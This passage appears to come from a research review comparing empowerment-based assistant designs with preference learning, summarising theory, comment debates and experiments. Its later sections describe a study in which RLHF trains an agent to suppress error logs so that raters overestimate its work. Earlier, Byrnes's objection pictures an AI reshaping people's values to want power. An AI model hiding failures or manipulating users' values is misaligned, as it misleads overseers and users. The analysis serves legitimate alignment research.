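Effective empowerment depends only on behaviour and its effects, so it is the same for all three explanations in the drinks table. This means it has no identifiability problem, but also that it cannot detect swapped labels. In the example with β = 2, reversing the signs leaves the behaviour and the bits unchanged but lowers the person's chance of getting the drink they want from 88% to 12%.

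The theorem that links effective empowerment to reward excludes this case by assuming that β is positive, which behaviour alone can't confirm. Training doesn't require this assumption, but the claim that the assistant helps people depends on it. Preference learning methods usually rely on it too.

### Half of an unidentifiable pair

The human model in Heitzig and Potham's measure is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A pure version of the design therefore needs only the planner from their planner-reward pair and doesn't have to estimate the reward. Heitzig and Potham consider this an advantage because people's goals change, may be impossible to identify, and are always uncertain.

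Behaviour doesn't identify the planner either. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every planner capable of producing the observed behaviour does so under some reward function. The designer therefore has to get the planner from another source, and Heitzig and Potham say that "wishful thinking" could enter through the model of human behaviour.

Once the robot has a planner, it needs little extra information to learn about the goal. In the corridor example, Heitzig and Potham's robot needs to know how often people turn towards their goal, so that it can work out how easily someone could reach the kitchen or the garden. With an even prior, it could use the same figure to infer the goal from a single turn. A robot with the pure design already has most of the information needed to infer the goal, but is built not to do so.

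This can be a sensible choice if the planner is wrong. Suppose a person wants coffee, but somebody has swapped the labels on the machine. The robot doesn't know this. It assumes that people get the drink they want 90% of the time, and it sees the person take tea three times in a row. Starting from an even prior, it becomes 99.9% sure that they want tea. It can then remove the coffee so that the machine serves tea whichever button the person presses.

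| Design | Score for keeping both drinks | Score for serving only tea | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure goal-based measure, ζ = 2 | 1.62 | 1.00 | Keeps both |
| The same measure with learned goal probabilities | 0.81 | 0.999 | Removes coffee |
| Preference learner | 0.90 | 0.999 | Removes coffee |

(The first two rows leave out the logarithm, which doesn't change the ranking.)

The pure empowerment robot doesn't take the labels into account, so the person gets coffee only when they press the wrong button. But the coffee is still available once somebody corrects the labels. The hybrid uses its planner twice, first to infer the goal and then to calculate how easily the person can reach it, so a single planner error affects both steps.

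The protection makes the person worse off when the planner is right. If they do want tea, the pure robot leaves them with a 90% chance of getting it, when it could have guaranteed the tea.

A hybrid with learned goals doesn't need less knowledge of people than a preference learner does. Both need a planner and a goal prior, and the hybrid also needs settings for its empowerment term.

### Cannell's division between the short and the long run

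A hybrid could still need less knowledge if it learned only some of a person's wants. Cannell proposes such a design. In his original post, he argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only has to empower people. In the comments, he narrows the claim to long-run values and says this is why the title now includes "almost".

Cannell's first premise is that long-run plans converge. Most people with ambitious plans first need money, health, knowledge and allies, whatever they eventually intend to do. More formally, he says that as the weight an agent gives the distant future approaches the weight it gives the present, planning for empowerment and planning for the agent's true values converge on the same actions. He says this holds for a wide class of values, with exceptions such as a wish to die.

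This premise is plausible for the early part of a plan. Someone who wants to found a school and someone who wants to sail round the world might both save for twenty years. But their plans differ once they spend the money, and Cannell himself notes that the plans of agents with different aims look alike at first and diverge later. An assistant that knows only the shared part of the plan can help with the saving, but it can't tell when the person has saved enough.

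The second premise is that short-run wants are much easier to model. Cannell would have the assistant learn these wants directly, such as the wish to spend $100 on a good meal. He acknowledges that he didn't investigate this part much, and he offers no experiment to support it.

A hybrid may have some advantage here, because an assistant can ask after dinner whether the meal was worth it, but it can't find out today whether a person will be glad of a decision in forty years. However, the identifiability problem applies to short-run choices too, since someone who orders dessert every night may enjoy it or may wish they could stop. The assistant still has to decide which answers and actions reflect what the person wants.

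Cannell's third premise is that long-run values are hard to predict and likely to change. Small errors in a model of them would grow over time, and an AI that locked them in could do lasting damage. He concludes that an assistant should learn what people want in the short run and use empowerment for the rest.

The conclusion doesn't mention that a hybrid must also learn how to trade off the short run against the long run. Suppose the $100 for dinner would grow to $432 if invested for 30 years at 5%. An assistant that discounts future money by 3% a year values the investment at $178 today and advises against a dinner worth $100 to the person. At 7%, the investment is worth $57 today, and the assistant books the table. Cannell suggests matching the discount rate to the person's own. But an impatient person and a patient one who gives in to temptation may spend their money in the same way, so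 the assistant can't determine the rate from behaviour either.

Cannell also says that, for a wide class of values, maximizing empowerment is equivalent to planning for the most spread-out distribution over what people might want. If this is right, a preference learner can get the same long-run behaviour without a separate empowerment term by being equally unsure about distant values.

### Objections to Cannell's argument, and his answers

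Several commenters on Cannell's post objected. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI maximizing someone's power would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed, and added that such an AI would want people to *want* to accumulate resources. It would have no reason to preserve anybody's particular values.

In Byrnes's first example, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, the AI spends Monday making the person want power more, and from Tuesday the person gathers more resources themselves. The first outcome is good and the second is bad, but both leave the person with more power, and Byrnes doesn't see how an empowerment formula would distinguish them.

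Cannell answers that an AI more capable than humans could create wealth for people more effectively than it could retrain them to create it. This makes retraining less attractive in Byrnes's example, but it doesn't rule out changing people's values as well. Cannell accepts that an AI might influence people towards greater future empowerment and eventually seek to change some parts of their minds. He expects such changes to be in their long-term interest, which assumes that empowerment is a good measure of that interest.

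On hoarding, Cannell accepts that long-run empowerment favours saving, and relies on learned short-run wants to balance it. He also argues that people who seem to spend empowerment are often converting it into another kind. For example, he says that tourists who take a deep-sea submarine trip, a case another commenter had raised, exchange money for knowledge and for a story that strengthens their friendships. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception.

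To use this idea, an assistant would need an exchange rate between money and friendship. A person who values company highly and one who would rather be alone should get different advice about the same trip, even if the trip changes their options in the same way. The assistant can learn each person's rate only by learning what they care about.

In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell suggested that the AI could maximize people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they use it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the AI's reason to stop people from using up their empowerment after that date. The designer would still have to choose the date and prevent the AI from changing what people want before then.

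The most important disagreement is about the far future. Cannell argues that the values that depart most from empowerment are the least robust and the most likely to change. Byrnes replies, in the same comment as his other objections, that these values also determine what the future contains. It could be filled with paperclips, with matter arranged to produce pleasure, or with a varied society of humanity's descendants. An AI that cares only about power has no preference among these futures if they involve the same amount of it. Byrnes accepts that values will change, but wants the change to carry human values forward rather than replace them with arbitrary ones.

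Cannell responds that evolution optimized for something simple, the spread of genes, and still produced people with complex values. He expects competition among humanity's descendants to produce a varied society in a similar way, and thinks the values that depart from empowerment nearly all relate to sex. Byrnes objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, even if evolution originally favoured these desires because they were useful.

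Byrnes has the better argument here. A process that once produced values people like might produce very different ones under other conditions, and people would have no reason to welcome the result just because it was complex. Cannell's argument gives an assistant a good reason to protect someone's savings and health while it is unsure of their plans, but it doesn't show that the assistant can avoid learning the values those resources would serve.

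### What language models already know about people

The case for avoiding preference learning was stronger when an assistant had to start from almost nothing. A language model starts with broad information about what people want, because it was trained on text in which they describe their wishes, regrets and mistakes. Inference over many possible goals has also improved, as AssistanceZero showed in Minecraft.

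Both recent empowerment designs use general knowledge about people or propose to. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. They expect this to remove the need for data on a particular person's possible goals and to reduce the risk from a wrong model of them. But a language model that can list the kitchen and the garden as possible destinations probably also has information about which is more common at lunchtime. A designer can choose to keep only the list, but a preference learner can also use the frequencies as a prior over goals.

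Ellis and colleagues go further and use a language model as their model of the programmer, using its probabilities to choose where each suggestion ends. In training, they assume that programmers would have accepted a suggestion that matched the code they actually wrote. They describe their method as assistance that doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal.

The language model's probabilities can still depend heavily on the person's goal. Suppose a programmer is about to sort a list of messages, and 70% of programmers want the newest first. If programmers write the code that matches their goal 98% of the time, the model gives newest-first code a probability of about 69%. An assistant that only writes code above a threshold of 80% stops and lets the programmer choose. If an earlier comment mentions "latest messages" and makes the newest-first goal 99% likely, the probability rises to 97%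 and the assistant writes the line. The prediction changes just as it would if the assistant had inferred the goal, even though nobody has labelled it.

A preference learner with the same language model could behave identically to the hybrid. If a wrong line adds four times as much work for the programmer as a right one saves, the learner should write the line only when it is more than 80% sure the line is right. The threshold then directly reflects how much work a mistake adds, which a designer can measure.

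The user study supports this way of deciding when to stop. Participants accepted suggestions 31% more often than with the baseline and tended to delete 26% fewer accepted characters. Training without ratings is also a practical advantage, but it depends on a language model that already predicts people well, and that model would help a preference learner too.

Language models may also supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. Text contains many judgements about whether someone did what they wanted or made a mistake. A model trained on these judgements will usually infer that a person who keeps getting the wrong drink has misread the label, not that they want to be disappointed. This is consistent with their theorem because the assumptions come from what people say about each other, not from behaviour alone.

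People's judgements about behaviour and values vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people's reports of their own values depended on the order of the questions. General knowledge about people also leaves much unknown about any one person. A language model may have learned that most travellers to Italy consider Rome, but a particular traveller may want to visit the village where their grandmother lived.

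An assistant can ask the traveller where they want to go. Asking is less useful when a person's statements conflict. Suppose a saver asks for a locked account in the morning and for the money in the evening. A language model can describe both requests well, but the designer still has to decide which one the assistant should follow. An assistant that maximizes open options would follow the evening request, without evidence that it is the one the saver would endorse.

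## Experiments in which the goal is unknown or wrongly modelled

Hybrids should do best when the assistant doesn't know the goal, or when its model of the goal or the person is wrong. Researchers have tested this in grid worlds, video games and a code editor. Most of the experiments compare pure empowerment with some form of goal inference, and only one adds an empowerment term to a learner that already has a reward. The results depend largely on how good the competing assistant was.

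### A person boxed in by heavy blocks

In 2020, Du and colleagues put a simulated person on a grid with blocks that only the assistant can move. The person walks towards a goal square that the assistant can't see. In the harder of the two main set-ups, the person starts in the middle with a block on each side.

One assistant keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities each time the person acts. The other ignores goals and instead simulates 1,000 possible continuations, counts the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. Each assistant had 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

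| Assistant | Goals it considers | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Two, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference | Two, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference | Every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | None | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | The right one | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference fails when the assistant moves a block onto the true goal. The person walks up to the block and waits, but the assistant learns nothing from this, and neither makes progress before time runs out. The empowerment assistant doesn't use a list of possible goals, so it can't fail because that list is wrong.

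When goal inference has a short, correct list of possible goals, both assistants always succeed, but the person needs 87% more steps with the empowerment assistant. The gap is 20% when the person starts in a corner behind two blocks. In that set-up, goal inference still succeeds in 92% of trials when the goal is missing from its list and in 90% when the list includes every square. The average step counts leave out failed trials, which makes assistants that sometimes fail look better than they should.

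Which assistant is preferable depends on how often the goal is missing from the short list and how long a failure lasts. If a failure lasts the full 1,000 steps, empowerment is better, based on the figures in the table, once the goal is missing more than 0.5% of the time. If someone can rescue the person after 20 steps, that threshold rises to 27%.

In the row where the list includes every square, the fault lies in how the assistant interprets waiting or plans its moves. The goal prior isn't wrong, because the true goal is always on the list. Suppose the assistant gives the covered square a 2% chance of being the goal. If people wait beside a covered goal 95% of the time but otherwise pause only 10% of the time, three pauses in a row raise that chance to about 95%. A preference learner with this human model would soon move the block.

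Waiting longer can't help an assistant infer a goal that is missing from its list, so the 55% result is better evidence for empowerment. But a preference learner doesn't need a fixed list. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble coloured blocks and must generate possible goals itself at every step. The paper warns that a helper can incur large penalties if it commits to a wrong goal too early, as Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant did.

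Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would switch to empowerment when the person gets stuck, but they didn't test it on the grid. It would probably work there because the person stands next to the block, so moving it gives them more room. The goal is under the block, but that doesn't affect the empowerment measure. A block covers one square wherever it is, so if the person waited further away, moving it might not increase the number of squares they could reach.

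The approach also had trouble on more crowded grids. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues repeated the task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 obstacles. With two, their new empowerment method and the older one, which uses the variance of simulated final positions, earned similar rewards. With more, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new one did much better. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

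### Adding the bonus to a learner that already has a reward

The lunar lander study by Du and colleagues tests a hybrid more directly. The copilot can't see the landing site, so it must infer the pilot's aim from the last 20 control inputs. One version learns only from its reward for landing at the site, while the other also gets the small variance bonus.

The researchers first tried both versions with simulated pilots, each with a different weakness.

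| Simulated pilot | Landings alone | With the plain copilot | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Only steers sideways | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes, and the plain copilot made that pilot worse. The bonus made almost no difference with the pilot that repeated its actions.

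Twenty people then flew 50 episodes with each copilot, half starting with one version and half with the other. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the plain copilot and 33% of the time with the bonus copilot, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55. They rated their own control higher with it too, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

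The bonus helped because it made the copilot steady the craft. Participants said they lost some control over the side thrusters but could cope because the craft moved more slowly. A stable craft is useful wherever the pilot wants to land, so this help plausibly doesn't depend on knowing the goal.

Faster learning could also explain the result. Each copilot trained for only 500 episodes with a simulated pilot before working with a participant. Landings are rare at first, so the plain copilot had little to learn from, while the copilot with the bonus received a signal in every position. Du and colleagues expected the bonus to produce a useful assistant sooner. A simple penalty for speed and tilt might have had the same effect, and a preference learner can include one in its reward.

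The two versions didn't get equal tuning either. The researchers searched a wide range of weights for the bonus but report no comparable search for the plain copilot. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus improved this learner, but weaker evidence that it would improve a well-trained one.

### Cooking with a partner whose aim is easy to guess

Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by preparing dishes. The assistant's partner was a simulated cook that imitates human players.

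The assistant learns to make two predictions about what the kitchen will look like later, one using the cook's current action and one without it. If the first is much more accurate, the cook's action is making a difference, and the assistant gets a higher reward.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
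| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment beat random moves by 21%, 40% and 32%. This is more direct evidence of usefulness than the paper's theorem about reward.

The comparison with reward inference is much less informative. The reward-inference assistant used an existing algorithm that learns to imitate the cook and infers a reward from the imitation. It did no better than random moves on two of the three layouts, and in the cramped room it scored 30 points less than random. It hadn't learned the cook's reward in any useful sense, so beating it doesn't show that empowerment is better than good preference learning.

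Overcooked is also an easy setting for a preference learner with a sensible prior, because nearly every player wants to deliver dishes. Myers and colleagues don't report the score of an assistant trained on that goal, which would have shown how much of the possible improvement their method achieved.

One of their examples shows why the difference might matter. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waits for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another, although a second pot is nearly full. This follows the cook's lead and increases the effect of the cook's choice. An assistant that knew the cook wanted soup quickly might have finished filling the second pot.

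### Code suggestions that stop early

Ellis and colleagues tested their coding assistant with simulated programmers and then with real ones. The method is designed to learn from programs people have written, but in these experiments a language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the training solutions to 4,138 programming problems.

In the simulations, another language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to 10 tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table gives results on 554 problems for assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the programmer.

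| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for empowerment | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens per suggestion | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Trained to write the programmer's next 20 tokens | 9.7% | 16.5% |

The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. But the fine-tuned assistant in the last row did worse than the model it started from. Compared with that untrained model, empowerment training increased the number of problems solved by 66%. The gain was much smaller for an assistant based on another model, Qwen3 8B. It solved 21.8% of problems after empowerment training and 19.8% with its suggestions cut to 10 tokens, each with a standard error of 1.9 points.

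The table also shows that a high acceptance rate can be misleading. The simulated programmer accepted more than half of the very short suggestions but solved fewer problems with them. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a measure that gives credit only for correct programs and reduces that credit for every token the programmer reads or writes. Empowerment training also did best on this measure. However, they report no results for the simulated programmer working alone, so it isn't clear how much any of the assistants helped.

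In the user study, 18 people worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent up to 25 minutes on it without help, then up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One assistant had the empowerment training, and the other was the model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

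Fourteen of the 18 people (the 78% that the paper reports) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 94%. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

| Average in the user study | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
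| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 31% higher acceptance rate is a gain of less than two percentage points. These averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and about 21 from the untrained model. The big difference was in the amount of text, as the untrained model showed people about three times as many characters. They may have preferred the empowerment assistant mainly because it interrupted them less.

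This is still a real benefit, and the training produced it without ratings. But people's preferences did influence the design through a pilot study, which the researchers used to choose which versions to compare. Participants tended to like an assistant trained with a very low threshold. The training text had to have a probability of at least 80% in the simulations, but only about 6% in the user study. As a trade-off between right and wrong suggestions, 6% makes sense only if a right one saves about 15 times as much effort as a wrong one wastes.

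The study did not include an assistant trained on programmers' preferences for this task. Such an assistant could learn from the accept and reject decisions that the editor recorded, and it might also learn to make fewer and shorter suggestions. The participants had spent time on the problem before they saw either assistant, so many of them probably knew what they wanted to write. The experiment was therefore a better test of whether an assistant can help without getting in the way than of whether it can help someone who hasn't decided what to write.

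### People the assistant isn't trying to help

The experiments so far involve one person and one assistant. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. The user starts boxed into a corner of a grid, while the bystander can move freely. Both can reach their goals without taking anything from the other, and can even stand on the same goal square at once.

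In one layout, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The assistant never pulls the box back, because its objective doesn't include the bystander. All four goal-free objectives tested led to the same behavior, including the variance measure from the lunar lander study and a simple count of reachable states.

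Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and keys around to make 110 versions of this layout. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The researchers designed the layouts to include a bottleneck, and they acknowledge that the problem doesn't arise in every space. The results don't measure how often it would happen in homes or hospitals.

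The revised version of the paper also tests an assistant that pursues the user's goal. Across the set-ups, bystanders lose control in 27% to 96% of layouts. The contrast is most striking when the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps. The goal-pursuing assistant then reduces the bystander's control in 96% of layouts, and the empowerment assistant in only 27%.

The paper's label for the other assistant, "goal inference", is misleading because the designers tell that assistant the user's goal. The apparent advantage for empowerment therefore doesn't show that uncertainty about the goal, or a wrong estimate of it, harms bystanders. An assistant that knows exactly what one person wants can still harm others if its objective leaves them out.

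The gap may not come from the objective either, because the assistant estimates empowerment by simulating a bystander who moves at random, while the real bystander in these experiments takes the shortest path to a goal. The real bystander reaches a hallway five squares straight ahead in five steps, but someone choosing among four directions at random follows that path about once in a thousand tries. The simulated bystander rarely gets in the user's way, so the empowerment assistant may estimate little benefit from freezing the bystander.

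Yang and colleagues suggest that the random model explains the gap, but they didn't test this by giving both assistants the same model of the bystander. Until someone runs that test, the 27% figure isn't evidence that empowerment harms bystanders less. If they are right, a more accurate human model could make the empowerment assistant more harmful.

The assistant also treats the user as moving at random. The paper describes the resulting estimate as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it is a lower bound on channel capacity and can exceed effective empowerment. The resident who always takes the same one of eight doors has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, while assuming random choices gives an estimate of 3. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that measures influence from people's actual habits.

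One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's reward fell significantly compared with an assistant that considered only the user.

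That cost is relative to an assistant that may trap somebody else. In one layout that the revised paper examines in detail, the joint objective still gave both people more reward and more empowerment than an assistant that moved at random. So it can both help the user and protect the bystander, though it helps the user less. The paper doesn't include an assistant that pursues both people's goals, the corresponding design for a preference learner.

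The revised version also gives a condition under which a bystander must lose control overall. Roughly, the bystander's losses from actions that help the user at the bystander's expense must exceed any gains from the assistant's other behaviour. This condition is nearly true by definition, so it identifies what to measure but doesn't predict how large the losses and gains will be in a new setting.

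### A stronger preference learner

Preference learning can produce better assistants than the ones that lost to empowerment on the grid and in Overcooked. The Minecraft experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show how much the training method matters. They first trained an assistant in their assistance game with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It built none of the house, and only about 7% after several improvements. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

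Their own algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the builder will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves, using those predictions to estimate the reward of each. This assistant, which built about 27% of the house, had the same simulated builder and essentially the same objective as the failed attempts. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that preference learning doesn't work in this game.

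The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real people, who had completed 25% of the house on average after three minutes. In the same time, a builder trained to maximize reward, with some randomness in its choices, had completed 79%, and one that imitated recorded play had completed 9%. A builder that combined imitation with planning came closest to the real people, at 26%, and they used it to train their final assistant, although it drew on only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

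They then compared this assistant with two others, modelled on the way developers train language models.

| Assistant | Simulated builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder and acts when confident | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Solves the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the assistant that imitates an expert, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain why it lost. They left out full RLHF because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

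Real players' ratings agreed with the ranking. Each player built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they gave the assistance-game assistant 3.1, the one that imitates an expert 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone.

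The second row of the table is relevant to the debate about empowerment because that assistant predicts what the builder will do and acts only when confident, much like the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues. In Minecraft, this saved the builder about 2% of their actions. The two tasks are very different, and the Minecraft assistant had no training in when to stop. Still, the result suggests that an assistant that only finishes predictable work can miss much of the help it could give by planning around the person's goal.

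A preference learner can also give help that doesn't depend on the exact goal. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the house. Their assistant learned to dig out the foundation after watching the player outline it. It has no empowerment term, but it can take such steps early because they are useful for many of the houses it considers likely.

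The main gap in this evidence is that none of the test goals were far from the training goals. The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. The experiments didn't include a much harder case, such as a player who wanted a maze or a ruined tower. They did test, to some extent, whether an assistant can help when its model of the human is wrong. Assistants trained with one simulated builder usually still helped the others, and the final assistant helped real people. This shows that a preference learner can tolerate some error about how people act.

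Later research has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* extends assistance games to conversations that either side can end. A user can therefore respond to a wrong answer, whereas earlier work generally assumed that the exchange ended when the assistant acted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a block-building task with a fixed set of possible goals. It leaves out odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others, because they are extremely unlikely under every goal in the set, but a person with an unexpected goal might make such a move.

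Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact many times. They prove that the pair's reward approaches at least 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. Convergence may be slow, since halving the bound on the shortfall below 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds. The person also has to follow one of the algorithms, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who behave in unexpected ways.

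None of these studies compares a hybrid with a strong preference learner. The Minecraft experiments include a strong learner but don't test an empowerment assistant. The cooking and coding experiments test empowerment assistants, but not against a strong learner. The lunar lander study comes closest because it compares two copilots that differ only in the empowerment bonus, but its baseline was weak, since people using the copilot without the bonus landed only 17% of the time.

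## When the person or the assistant sees only part of the situation

Someone who asks a coding agent to install a program usually reads a short report instead of the pages of output behind it, so the agent can make its work look better without making it better. The agent reads the request but doesn't know what the person believes or will do next, so it can misjudge what would help. Both are cases of *partial observability*. Defenders of hybrids can argue that an empowerment term protects people in both cases, because it rewards the person's influence rather than their approval.

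### How ratings come to reward appearances

The usual theory of RLHF assumes that raters see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the result with the higher expected reward under that belief. A training method that ignores this learns to reward how the work looks to the rater, even with unlimited data.

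In the paper's main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. It can use normal logging or add a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log either way. A suppressed failure leaves a log that ends after the driver, as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1.

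Suppose the installation works half the time. A rater who sees the short log thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure (a total of −5) or never tried (a total of 1), so the rater values the short log at the average, −2.

| | Normal logging | Errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Total if the installation works | 11 | 11 |
| True total if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Total if it fails, as the rater judges it | −4 | −2 |
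| True average | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average as the rater judges it | 3.5 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to suppress errors, even though this is worse for the person. It would avoid this only if raters were more than 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent leads people to overestimate its results more than a reference policy would and scores higher as a result.

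Very suspicious raters cause a different failure. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that short logs conceal failures values the short log at −4.4. The rater prefers an open attempt to install CUDA, which is worth −2.5 on average, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

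They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also applies to direct preference optimization. It doesn't establish how often such cases arise or how much harm they do, which depends on what raters can see and how they interpret gaps in the log.

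### Why an assistant with the right goal may hide things

An assistant might hide information for reasons other than ratings. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistants that share the person's true reward in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the person does best by not running it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only when the installation worked and get 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns logging on.

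Emmons and colleagues say an action *interferes* with what the person observes if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person more information. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may have to. Suppose a list shows eight available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which two will work with the person's other software. A person who picks at random succeeds 25% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the other six from the list.

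A person who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one, because the short list shows which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary if we judge the assistant's whole policy this way, rather than each deletion separately. They also prove that an assistant that can send the person unlimited messages doesn't need to interfere. It could leave all eight versions on the list and mark the two that work. They point out that, in practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

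An assistant may also hide information because people make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With the summary, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets an average value of 3.93. With the manual, they choose correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is small, and their average is 3.86. An assistant that relies on this human model would therefore withhold the manual. The gain is small and comes from the model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

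The assistant can do more damage if it misjudges how well a person chooses. Emmons and colleagues simulate a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes that are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The person sees one attribute of each product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of two products. The assistant can hide products before the person chooses. If the person chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, which leaves the person no choice.

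The expected values in this set-up are easy to calculate for someone who picks at random and for someone who always picks the best product they can see.

| Products hidden | Value for a random chooser | Value for a reliable chooser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| The one that looks worst to the assistant | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| All but the one that looks best to the assistant | 1.21 | 1.21 |

An option bonus would help a reliable chooser whom the assistant mistakes for a random one. With a weight of 0.1 per bit, the assistant would hide only one product, and the reliable chooser would gain 0.14 compared with having no choice. But a person who does choose at random would lose 0.16. The bonus therefore helps on average only if more than 52% of the people the assistant takes for random choosers are reliable. A preference learner given this error rate would do at least as well without a bonus.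 It would hide two products if the rate was between 50% and 62.5%, and only one if it was higher. Marking the promising products would avoid much of this trade-off, because the reliable chooser could then combine the assistant's information with their own.

### Whether an empowerment term discourages hiding

The defenders' best argument here uses the original definition of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's influence on what its own sensor later registers, not on the world as a whole. A person who can run any of four commands, each of which prints a different message, has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant suppresses all the messages, the person can't tell the commands apart and empowerment falls to 0, even though the commands still do different things. More generally, a theorem of information theory shows that deleting or blurring parts of a reading by a fixed rule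 can never increase the information it carries about the person's actions. Ratings, however, can rise when the assistant hides information, as the suppressed error shows.

This protection covers only the effects of the person's own actions. In the logging example, the person either runs the experiment and sees a result or a crash, or doesn't run it and sees neither. This observation always reveals which action they took, so they have 1 bit of empowerment with or without the log. The log is worth 0.5 to them but adds no empowerment, so an assistant that maximizes channel capacity has no reason to turn it on.

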